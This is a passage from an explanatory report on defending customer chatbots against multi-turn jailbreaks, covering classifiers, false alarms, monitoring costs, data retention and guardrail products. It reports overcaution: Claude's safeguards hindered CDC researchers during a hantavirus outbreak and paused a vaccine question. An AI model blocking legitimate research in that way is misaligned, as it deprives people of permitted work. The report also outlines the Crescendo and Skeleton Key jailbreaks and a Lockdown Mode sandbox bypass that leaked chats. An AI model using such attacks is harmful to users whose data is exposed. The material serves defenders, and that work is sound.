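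It also raised many false alarms. The GPT-4.1-mini classifier used in this test flagged 45 of 100 harmless messages, and a Claude Sonnet classifier flagged 16. With so many warnings, some of the improvement may have come from reminding the model to be careful, and a fixed reminder on every message might have had much the same effect. The harmless messages came from XSTest, not from patients' conversations, so the false alarm rate in a clinic could be quite different.

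The attacker had instructions to identify the chatbot's defence and exploit it. Sheoran and Hao do not say whether the attacker wrote new attacks against the version with warnings or they reused the earlier conversations. If they reused them, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the warnings, and the 26.6% figure may be too optimistic.

### Training the model on conversations

Developers can also train the chatbot's own model to recognise an attack as it develops. *Not All Turns Matter* uses successful attacks to find the earlier turns that made the final harmful answer possible, then trains the model how to respond at those turns as well as at the last one. This lowered the success rates of both multi-turn and single-turn attacks more than training on the final turn alone, and the model kept most of its general ability.

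*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write down the user's apparent intent at every turn, decide whether to comply, and then reply. In one version, the model can also redirect the user to something safe. The training reward can come from a separate model that judges whether the reply was safe, or from a simple rule that checks whether the decision to comply or refuse was correct. The rule requires conversations already labelled as harmful or harmless.

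This approach doesn't require sending the right text to an external check, because the model already receives the whole context. But a deployer that uses a closed model usually has to rely on the model's developer to do the training, whereas it can add a guardrail itself.

### Shortening or resetting the context

A deployer can also send the model less of the conversation, by including only the last few turns, replacing older turns with a summary, or starting afresh after a certain number of messages. This should help if the history makes the model more compliant, as it did for GPT-4o Mini in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests. But the model also loses information that honest users gave it earlier.

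Keeping only the last two or three turns would still leave many attacks intact, because successful five-turn attacks needed only about half of their messages in Wei and colleagues' tests. Dropping the earlier turns could also help an attacker by removing refusals that were protecting the model.

Clearing the conversation history would probably have opposite effects on two models that Sheoran and Hao tested. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers at similar rates on the first turn, 34.8% and 31.8%. With the same attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose to 78.8% by turn four, while Claude's fell to 4.1%. Claude explicitly described the user's manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn one and 38.8% at turn four. Clearing the history might have protected GPT-4.1-mini, but it would have removed evidence that Claude was apparently using. With a stronger attacker, Claude's unsafe rate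 rose to 49.4% at turn two, so a longer history did not always make it safer.

A deployer could clear the model's context, so that the earlier conversation no longer affects it, but keep the full transcript for an external monitor that continues to count warning signs. THRD applies the same principle more strictly by making its refusals permanent. When Ma and colleagues let the conversation resume after a refusal, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. An attacker would get the same effect by opening a new chat, unless the deployer linked the two conversations.

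## What do these defences cost, and what do they miss?

Harmless users usually suffer most from these defences, because attacks are so rare that most alarms are false. Checking conversations also takes computing time, though caching and quick first checks can save most of it. Privacy is harder to protect. A check on one conversation can use text that the application already holds, but linking conversations means storing what people write, often for weeks. Even then, some attacks leave no evidence in anything the defender can read.

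### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's million conversations are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so under 2% of its 5,095 alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

where a is the share of conversations that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations it flags. The detector is equally accurate in every row of this table.

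| Attacks per million conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

For the most serious harms, a large public chatbot may face more false alarms per real attack than the top row shows. According to Antena 3's Romanian summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, and the users known to have asked about poisons and biological weapons numbered in the hundreds. Even if 1,000 such requests arrived on one day, they would be one in 2.5 million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of requests would raise 12.5 million false alarms that day.

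False alarms are also unevenly spread across users. A nurse who asks about overdoses every week may set off the detector repeatedly. A chatbot can therefore be nearly useless to one profession even when the average false-alarm rate is 0.5%.

### What to do with an alarm

Blocking every flagged conversation in the first example would turn away about 53 harmless users for each attack it stopped. That is worthwhile only if letting an attack through does at least 53 times as much harm as blocking a harmless conversation. A reply that supplies the missing step in making a weapon clearly does that much harm, but the kitchenware shop's holiday itinerary doesn't, and the shop would lose more by annoying customers than it saved by stopping attacks. If one conversation in 100 were an attack, blocking would turn away only about one harmless user for every two attacks stopped, and the shop might reasonably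 do it.

A second, more careful check before anyone is blocked can raise the share of alarms that are real. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 250 false ones remain, so about a quarter are now real, but the second check has also dismissed nine or ten real attacks. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same technical vocabulary triggers both, the second will dismiss far fewer of the false alarms.

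Human review becomes practical at about this number of alarms. At three minutes each, the original 5,095 alarms would take 255 hours to read, and the remaining 336 would take about 17. But a customer won't wait for a reviewer in the middle of a chat, so human review suits decisions that can be delayed, such as suspending an account or approving a large refund.

A false alarm does less harm if the service responds more cautiously instead of blocking the user. The bank's assistant could keep answering questions but lose access to its payment tools for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Fable 5, where a less capable model answers any request that a classifier flags. At the model's launch in June 2026, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If the rate were 4%, that would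 be 40,000 sessions in every million, far more than a service could reasonably block.

The deployer then has to decide whether to tell the user. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic at first used safeguards that users could not see. The company explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. After complaints, it apologised and made the safeguards visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined them. Even if invisible safeguards cause few false positives, the users affected receive a worse answer without knowing why, so they cannot appeal or go elsewhere.

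### Claude and the hantavirus researchers

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions had interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends adds that the researchers were trying to work with information about a pathogen. Neither its account nor The Next Web's specifies the requests, the Claude model or how the matter ended, so it is unclear whether Claude refused a single question or obstructed the work for days.

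The outbreak was probably the one on a cruise ship travelling from Argentina to Antarctica. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'The CDC is not even a player.'* (2026), three people had died by early May, and the CDC was preparing to meet American passengers in the Canary Islands. That month, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user posting as pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The application paused the chat, with a notice that its filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats", and offered an older model. This one anonymous report has no known connection to the CDC, but it shows how ordinary a blocked question could be.

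Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with much broader restrictions than before, blocking almost all biology queries. The company judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing.

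Most of the improvement was for everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which would include much of what a CDC researcher might ask. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many more it misses.

### Access for verified professionals

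Even a better classifier can't always tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, because the two may send the same messages. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be used for good or harm, so the decision to answer would depend partly on who is asking.

AI companies have adopted versions of this idea. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. It later began offering one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has safeguards adapted to security work and the life sciences and is open only to approved users, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

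Access for biologists came slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up a programme with the US government. By November, researchers could apply for advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

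The security programme's application process gives an idea of the burden. An organisation submits details for verification, a description of its work and a statement about its security controls, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply only for the "Defense" tier. If a life-science scheme took as long, a public health agency would need to enrol before an outbreak to avoid waiting for approval while people were falling ill.

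Verification also makes an approved account more attractive to steal, which is partly why the provider still has to monitor its use. Anthropic requires data retention for participants in the security programme, with an exception for some organisations. Researchers may therefore give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals.

### Computing cost and delay

The simplest conversation-aware check rereads the whole transcript at every turn. If each turn adds w words, the total read over n turns is

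w + 2w + … + nw = wn(n + 1)/2

If a check processes the whole conversation again at every turn, it processes 63,000 words over 20 turns of 300 words each, although the finished conversation contains only 6,000. Doubling the length to 40 turns raises the total to 246,000, almost four times as much, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

At about three words for every four tokens, 63,000 words is 84,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), so using it for the check would cost about 84 cents per conversation, compared with 8 cents to read the transcript once. Few companies would use such an expensive model as a guardrail, but the difference would also be tenfold with a cheaper model.

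Caching removes most of this repetition. The computer stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it processes only the new turn. In the 20-turn conversation, 57,000 of the 63,000 words are repeats. If repeated text costs a tenth as much as new text, all the checks together cost the same as reading 11,700 new words. Anthropic cut its price for reusing processed text by 75% with Fable 5.1, and a cut of that size would lower this to 7,425 words, not much more than reading the conversation once.

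The saving from caching depends on the beginning of the text staying the same. If the deployer replaces old turns with a new summary, or places an updated risk score above the transcript, the model has to reprocess everything from that point on. Caches also expire, so answering a customer who returns after lunch may cost more than answering one who replies immediately.

Staged checks like Anthropic's, in which a small classifier screens turns for a larger one, also reduce the cost. If the small classifier costs a twentieth as much as the large one and passes on 5% of turns, the combined cost is about a tenth of running the large one every time. But the large classifier never receives an attack that the small one misses. If the small one reads only the newest message, the system is again vulnerable to attacks spread across several turns.

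A deployer could also check less often. Checking the 20-turn transcript only at turns 5, 10, 15 and 20 would mean reading 15,000 words instead of 63,000. But many of the attacks in earlier tests succeeded within five turns, so the first check might come too late.

Delay depends on when the check runs. A check on the user's message can run while the model is writing, and if it finishes first, the user notices no delay. A check on a finished draft has to hold the reply back, and THRD's 15 to 22 seconds per turn would be too slow for most customer chats. Slower checks can run after the user has the answer, which is too late to prevent the first harmful reply but can lead to a suspension before the attacker returns.

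### What monitoring requires people to give up

The application already stores the current transcript, so checking it requires little extra data collection unless the deployer sends it to another company's guardrail. To recognise a task divided across several conversations, the monitor also needs old conversations and a way to link them, such as an account, a payment card or a network address.

Anthropic introduced a policy of this kind with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Under the policy, the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days, including those from business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons for looking across requests: an attacker may send hundreds of variations of one prompt, and an espionage or extortion campaign may be visible only when its requests are read together. Anthropic also told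 iTnews that retained data would help it reduce false positives (*Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*).

Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If its systems flag a consumer chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic can keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It applies the same periods to its commercial products. Because there are so many false alarms, some of the flagged chats it keeps will be harmless.

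The 30-day retention rule covers only the most capable models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible customers could still use older models without retention, and some could temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal applications.

That exception was a temporary measure until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic. Any flags go to the customer's staff, who may already have clearance to read legally privileged or confidential material. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The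 Stack.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* again argues for comparing activity across sessions and accounts, which requires retaining data. The argument is more credible because retention had put off customers in regulated industries, giving Anthropic a commercial reason to avoid it. However, the company does not say how many attacks retention has exposed. Letting customers review their own flags is also less effective when the customer is the attacker than when someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

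A company with an ordinary support chatbot may need much less data. It needs only a count of each account's recent refusals to limit retries across conversations. If it also keeps risk scores, without the text, it can spot a customer whose messages are often slightly suspicious. Neither record would reveal a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts, because finding one requires the text of the messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A shop would therefore find it hard to justify storing a month of everyone's messages if a daily count of refusals would stop the misuse it faces.

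### What stays out of reach

Linking sessions creates false alarms. A thousand conversations form 499,500 possible pairs, so a monitor that wrongly linked one pair in 10,000 would produce about 50 false connections. Attackers can make their sessions harder to link by opening several accounts. If a shop doesn't require a login, it may have only a network address to link sessions by, and many innocent people can share that address. Requiring a verified account for risky functions helps, as does limiting each account's use. If a monitor deletes its records after 30 days, an attacker can also evade it by waiting.

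Attacks are even harder to detect when the attacker splits a task among several providers. Providers can tell one another about accounts and methods they have caught, but routinely pooling everyone's conversations would be a far greater intrusion than one company's 30-day archive. It may be more practical to block the attacker's next step outside the chatbot. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and businesses can fix the software flaws attackers hope to exploit.

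Logins can expose many false claims of identity, but Anthropic reported that some misuse involved stolen business credentials. A second proof of identity makes theft harder, and a sudden change in how an account behaves can reveal it afterwards. Anthropic relied partly on such evidence when it blocked several users whose work resembled bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that they had evaded geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic still did not know whether they meant any harm.

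A chatbot company's monitoring doesn't affect someone who runs an open-weight model privately without guardrails, and that person can often remove the model's trained refusals too. The developer can keep dangerous information out of the training data or decide not to release the model's files, but once the files are released, defenders have to rely on protecting the targets and restricting dangerous materials.

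Some requests are dangerous only because of facts outside the conversation. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request but acknowledged that such research can help scientists develop vaccines. Whether the experiment should go ahead depends on the laboratory's containment, staff and oversight, and a classifier can't inspect these the way a funder or biosafety committee can.

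The same problem arises in ordinary customer service. A customer who asks a bank's assistant to raise a payment limit may be buying a car or may be following a fraudster's instructions over the phone. The two transcripts could be identical, so the bank would do better to delay large payments to new recipients and have someone call the customer before sending them.

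## What have organisations done about it?

Some model developers have changed their own products to check earlier turns, run classifiers alongside their models or let users turn off features that could leak data. Suppliers also sell guardrails to deployers, but several of these read only the newest message unless the deployer sends more of the conversation. A company can therefore buy protection against jailbreaks and still have no check that takes earlier messages into account. Recommendations and product pages don't show how many companies have adopted the measures they describe, so the best evidence of measures in use comes from developers' accounts of their own services.

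### How developers responded to reported jailbreaks

Microsoft had to defend its own products against Crescendo, an attack its researchers had devised. It usually relied on a filter that rejected harmful prompts and on safety instructions in the system prompt. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that it could not at first detect Crescendo this way, because no single message was a threat and keywords alone were not enough to identify the attack.

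Microsoft then gave its input filters the earlier conversation as well as the newest message. According to Dicker Data, a technology distributor that summarised the work, Microsoft found that this made the Crescendo attack significantly less effective, even though the detectors had not changed. Microsoft also added an "AI Watchdog", a separate detection system trained on examples of attacks.

Microsoft's result is more encouraging than the academic tests in which Llama Guard missed almost every divided task. The type of attack may explain the difference, because the model's replies in a Crescendo attack become steadily more harmful, which gives a detector harmful text to detect. Microsoft was also assessing its own defence.

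Later in 2024, Microsoft described Skeleton Key, another multi-turn jailbreak that made a model ignore its guardrails. Microsoft responded much as companies ordinarily do to a software flaw. It shared the findings with other AI providers, used its Prompt Shields filter to block the attack on models it manages in its Azure cloud, and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants.

More recently, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of risk into account, and Anthropic developed classifiers that read the conversation, then paid outsiders to attack them. But paid testers look for what the rules reward, and Anthropic's rules covered only weapons of mass destruction, so the testers had no reason to check whether Claude would, for example, promise a customer a refund.

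Developers also ban accounts. OpenAI banned the users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons, but only after ChatGPT had answered them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign after the spies had broken into several organisations.

### Lockdown Mode and a way around it

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting protects against planted instructions that could make ChatGPT send a user's data elsewhere. OpenAI first offered it on enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it to personal accounts in June.

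With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. It cannot download files or use Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources, or Agent Mode, in which it carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI assumed that some planted instructions would get through, so it limited the network requests that could carry data out instead of trying to make the model better at spotting those instructions. A restriction of this kind applies equally on the first turn and the fiftieth, because the model cannot lift it. A bank gets the same advantage when its software checks every record lookup against the customer's login.

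Lockdown Mode leaves a good deal unprotected. OpenAI warns in a help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer, and that it cannot guarantee that no data will escape. The setting does not change ChatGPT's memory, conversation sharing, or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Owners of personal accounts can also turn it off for a single chat.

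In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust. It considers letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app riskier than letting it read from one, especially if an attacker might see what it writes. Reading also carries some risk, because it can give ChatGPT data that an attacker wants to steal.

OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Willison (2026) inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to extract data. Both could be right, since few people face such a determined attacker, but Willison's point matters more for a company that handles sensitive records.

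Check Point, which sells security products, found a way around the restriction. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page it has written. OpenAI confined these previews to a sandbox, an isolated area with limited permissions, but Check Point's researchers found that a preview could open a pop-up window outside it. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), an attacker could use this window to steal chat messages, and could deliver the attack through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT.

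The most serious form of the attack required no click from the victim, but it affected only ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that chatting with an attacker's customised ChatGPT was enough to send the victim's messages to the attacker, with no visible sign. Other forms relied on tricks such as a fake login page or a fake update that the victim had to download.

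OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions responsible on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked. The details became public on 5 November. A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had disclosed a different flaw in the same preview feature. That flaw could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once.

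The fault was in the application surrounding the model, so testing the model alone would not have found it. The bypass did not involve persuading the model to abandon its safety rules. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports Check Point's advice that organisations "look beyond model security" to their applications and connectors. Check Point has a commercial interest in this advice, but the flaw it found supports it.

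Like Lockdown Mode, the isolation around the environment where ChatGPT runs code has failed. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden connection from that environment to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use it to leak messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 20 February, according to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*.

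Restrictions in code can still be a good choice despite these failures. When OpenAI removed the two permissions, Check Point's route stopped working, whereas an attacker who meets a newly trained refusal can try other wording. But a company that relies on such a restriction has to test it and look for every feature that might provide another way out.

### What commercial guardrails read

A deployer that wants to add a guardrail can buy one or use free software. The products differ in how much of the conversation they read, which isn't clear from their names or advertised purposes. The table shows how much each one reads by default or in a typical setup, according to its documentation.

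| Supplier | Product | What it reads | Earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Prompt Shields | The user's prompt, plus any documents supplied with it | No separate field for them |
| AWS | Bedrock Guardrails, used with the Converse interface | All user and model messages, and the new reply | Included, unless the deployer marks only part of the text for checking |
| AWS | Bedrock's InvokeGuardrailChecks | One message or a sequence of messages | Included if the deployer sends them |
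| Google Cloud | Model Armor | A prompt or a reply | Depends on the text the deployer sends |
| NVIDIA | NeMo Guardrails, example self-checks of input | The user's newest message | Not included |
| OpenAI | Guardrails library, jailbreak check | The conversation | Included automatically |

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists four kinds of user attack that the product recognises: attempts to change the system's rules, role-play, encoded text, and an invented conversation pasted into one message. An attacker can attempt any of these in a single message, and the list does not include gradual escalation. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, a reference page for a 2024 preview, describes a request format with fields for the user's prompt and for documents, but none for the conversation history. A deployer could perhaps copy earlier messages into the prompt field, but would have to test whether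 the detector handled them well.

Microsoft extended its own filters to earlier turns in 2024, but Prompt Shields, the filter it sells to developers, appears to work mainly on single messages. Prompt Shields may do more when a customer runs it inside Microsoft's Foundry platform. The documentation for that version describes checks on user input and tool results but doesn't specify whether user input includes earlier messages, so customers would need to ask Microsoft.

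Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a more inclusive default. *AWS's Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that the guardrail assesses all the messages unless the deployer marks part of the text. It then generally assesses only the marked text, although some filters, such as one for banned words, may still read the rest. One use AWS suggests is marking only the latest message. A developer who copies that example to save money would remove the earlier turns from the check, perhaps without realising it.

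AWS does not promise that its default setting detects gradual escalation, which a guardrail could still miss if it assessed each message separately.

The Converse guardrail does not check the results that tools return or the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool. If an attacker plants instructions in a record that the chatbot looks up, they can reach the model without being checked by this guardrail. The guardrail does check the model's final reply, but by then the chatbot may have sent an email or changed an account.

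A newer AWS interface accepts a sequence of messages and scores it for jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt. AWS's *Concepts* explains that the interface only detects problems and never blocks anything. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests that the application use the scores to decide whether to block a message, try again or pass the case on. If the deployer doesn't build this step into its application, the interface will record attacks without stopping them.

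According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, deployers can set Google's Model Armor filter to flag only high-confidence matches, any suspicion at all, or something in between. The text the filter reads depends on how the deployer connects it. Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy* describes one setup, in which the deployer specifies where in the request to find the user's prompt. Bifrost, a third-party gateway between applications and models, sends Model Armor a single prompt or reply.

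NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, has a language model check each message by answering a question about it. In one example from NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the model decides whether a user's message is off-topic for a billing chatbot, and is given only that message from the conversation. If the kitchenware shop's assistant used such a check, the model would have no way to identify what "that" referred to when a customer asked the assistant to turn "that" into a plan. NVIDIA tells users to treat its example questions as a starting point and to evaluate them further before relying on them.

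OpenAI's Guardrails library is the clear exception. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes its check as conversation-aware and says it automatically analyses the history for attempts that build up over several turns. This describes only the design, so a deployer would still need to measure how many attacks the check catches and how many harmless customers it stops.

### When the history gets lost on the way

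Even a guardrail that could use the conversation history may never receive it, or may ignore it. The second problem affected two guardrails in the AI module for Drupal, a widely used system for building websites. According to the Drupal bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, the module passed the full conversation to both guardrails, but they checked only the final message. One of them restricts a chatbot to permitted topics, and a website owner who had turned it on would have had little reason to suspect the problem.

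Deployers sometimes choose to leave the conversation history out of a moderation check. A gateway called AISIX can send messages to Microsoft's moderation service before they reach the model. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, one AISIX setting first removes the system prompt and every part of the conversation that the model has already answered. This makes the check cheaper and avoids judging the same text repeatedly, but it also removes the earlier messages the check would need to recognise a multi-turn attack.

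A deployer can test for this problem harmlessly. The kitchenware shop could forbid travel as a subject, mention Liguria in one message, and ask for a plan for visiting "it" in the next. If the second message gets through, the shop can look at the guardrail's record to see what text it checked. AWS makes this fairly easy because its optional trace shows how many characters the guardrail checked, which was 39 of 72 in AWS's own example.

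When a guardrail replaces a customer's name or email address with a placeholder, AWS's trace still contains the original, so the trace needs careful handling. A company that copied every trace into its ordinary logs would be storing the personal data it had meant to hide.

### What deployers do with these tools

Suppliers recommend testing and monitoring as well as filters. AWS advises companies that build AI agents to keep a separate set of tests for multi-turn attacks, so that they can find new weaknesses after changing a feature or a model. Microsoft tells customers to keep monitoring alerts after its filter has blocked a jailbreak. That is sensible, because a blocked attempt shows that someone is trying to get past the filter, and the next attempt may not trigger an alert.

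Microsoft also describes a customer service company whose chatbot blocks suspicious messages or hands them to a human agent. The company is an illustration, not a named customer, so the example shows only what the product makes possible. The makers of Millie and The Librarian both repaired their assistants after someone reported a flaw, but the repairs don't show whether either company routinely tests for multi-turn attacks.

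Surveys need narrow questions to show what companies have done about multi-turn attacks. A manager could truthfully report that the company uses guardrails and has done red teaming even if the guardrail reads only one message at a time and the testers sent only single prompts. A useful survey would ask how many turns the testers used, whether they attacked the finished chatbot, and which parts of the conversation the guardrail received.

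### Cisco's three recommendations

Conley and Chang proposed three "rituals" for companies that release or deploy models: publishing success rates for each multi-turn strategy, holding a release for review if certain rates rise by more than 3 percentage points, and reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Cisco says none of this requires new tools. That may be true for a company that already runs both single-turn and multi-turn tests, but a shop with a support chatbot probably doesn't run both.

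Publishing a success rate for each attack strategy would help deployers choose a model that suits their use. The deployer of a storytelling app, for example, might worry most about role-play. But each rate would be based on fewer attempts than the overall figure. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, or roughly 93 per strategy if Cisco spread them evenly. At a success rate of 11%, the margin of error for one strategy would be at least 6 percentage points either way, so developers should also publish the number of attempts.

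The 3-point rule covers the three single-message manipulation methods and the three types of content with the highest success rates in Cisco's tests. The methods include impersonation and paraphrase, and the content types are hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate, 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts for a model, and each method or content type accounts for only some of them.

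Suppose a company tests each of the six with 100 prompts, and the true success rate is 30% both before and after an update. The measured rate for any one of them would rise by more than 3 points about 30% of the time by chance. If the six results varied independently, at least one would trigger a review after nearly nine out of ten updates. The company could reduce these false alarms by using more prompts or running each prompt several times.

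The rule also doesn't cover multi-turn results. An update that doubled the success rate of gradual escalation could still be released on time if single-message attacks worked no better than before. A company worried about multi-turn attacks would need a similar rule for them, with a threshold suited to the number of conversations it tests.

The 15-point rule measures the difference between the single-turn and multi-turn rates, not how high they are. It flags eight of the 15 models in Cisco's study, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study. It passes Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate was twice Nova 2 Lite's. Conley and Chang give single-turn rates of 2.19% to 3.64% for the Claude models, so the gap for Opus 4.6 must be between 12.6 and 14 points. The last row of the table below is hypothetical.

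| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Gap in points | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 26.2 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 16.20% | 12.6–14.0 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 21.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 with weaker single-turn refusals | 10% | 24.68% | 14.7 | No |

The rule therefore identifies models whose single-turn rate is misleading about their multi-turn rate. This is useful to a buyer who has seen only a single-turn score, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model that failed 60% of both tests would pass, and GPT-5.4 could pass by becoming easier to attack with single messages. Opus 4.6 is also so close to the threshold that a different sample of attacks could easily have put it on the other side.

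Separate limits on the single-turn and multi-turn rates would work better for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Flagging any model with either rate above 20% would also have flagged all eight, including Nova 2 Lite for its single-turn rate, and no developer could avoid the limit on one rate by making the other worse. The right limit depends on what the chatbot can do, and 20% would be far too high for one that could move money without further checks.

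Conley and Chang also suggest that buyers ask suppliers for both rates or commission their own multi-turn tests. They want developers to document how settings such as reasoning affect safety. Both ideas would help deployers, who otherwise have to discover these effects themselves.

### Measures for a customer chatbot, in order

The first measures below prevent the most serious harm and work even if nobody detects the attack. A company whose chatbot has no access to private records or tools can start with the third measure.

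1. **Check identity and permissions in software.** The application should take the customer's identity from the login and return only the records that person may see. This prevents an attacker from talking the chatbot into revealing another customer's data or resetting another customer's password.

2. **Restrict what each tool can do.** An email tool should write only to the address on file, and a payment should need confirmation outside the chat. These limits prevent phishing from the company's own address, data theft through planted instructions, and unauthorised transfers. The company should test them as carefully as it tests the model, and look for other features that could get around them.

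3. **Keep secrets out of the model's context.** Passwords, access keys and unpublished prices don't belong in the system prompt or in documents that the chatbot can retrieve for anyone. This keeps a leaked prompt from giving an attacker access to another system.

4. **Limit use across conversations.** A cap on messages, reply length and repeated refusals reduces the cost of people using the chatbot as a free language model. It also gives attackers fewer attempts. The company should apply the cap to each account or, if it doesn't require a login, to the best substitute it has.

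5. **Check the draft reply together with the conversation.** A check before delivery can stop offensive or off-topic replies, and it has a better chance of recognising a harmful task split into innocent-looking parts. The company should confirm that the guardrail receives the earlier turns and the reply, and that the application really withholds a reply when the guardrail flags it.

6. **Send consequential cases to staff.** An employee should approve unusual refunds and exceptions to company policy, and should take over when a customer appears to be in danger. This reduces the risk of false promises and unsafe advice, whether the customer is attacking the chatbot or has simply asked an ordinary question.

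7. **Test the finished chatbot over several turns.** The tests should use the same model settings, tools and guardrails as the live service, and include ordinary customers' conversations to measure false positives. Repeating them after each change prevents an update from quietly weakening a defence or blocking harmless customers.

8. **Keep transcripts for a limited time and restrict access to them.** Transcripts help the company answer misleading screenshots and disputed promises, and find other customers affected by the same flaw. Deleting transcripts when the company no longer needs them limits the damage if someone steals them.

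9. **Give outsiders a way to report problems, and staff a way to respond quickly.** The company should publish a contact address, ask for the full conversation, and make sure that someone can disable a tool or the whole chatbot at any hour. This shortens the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw that the other measures have missed.
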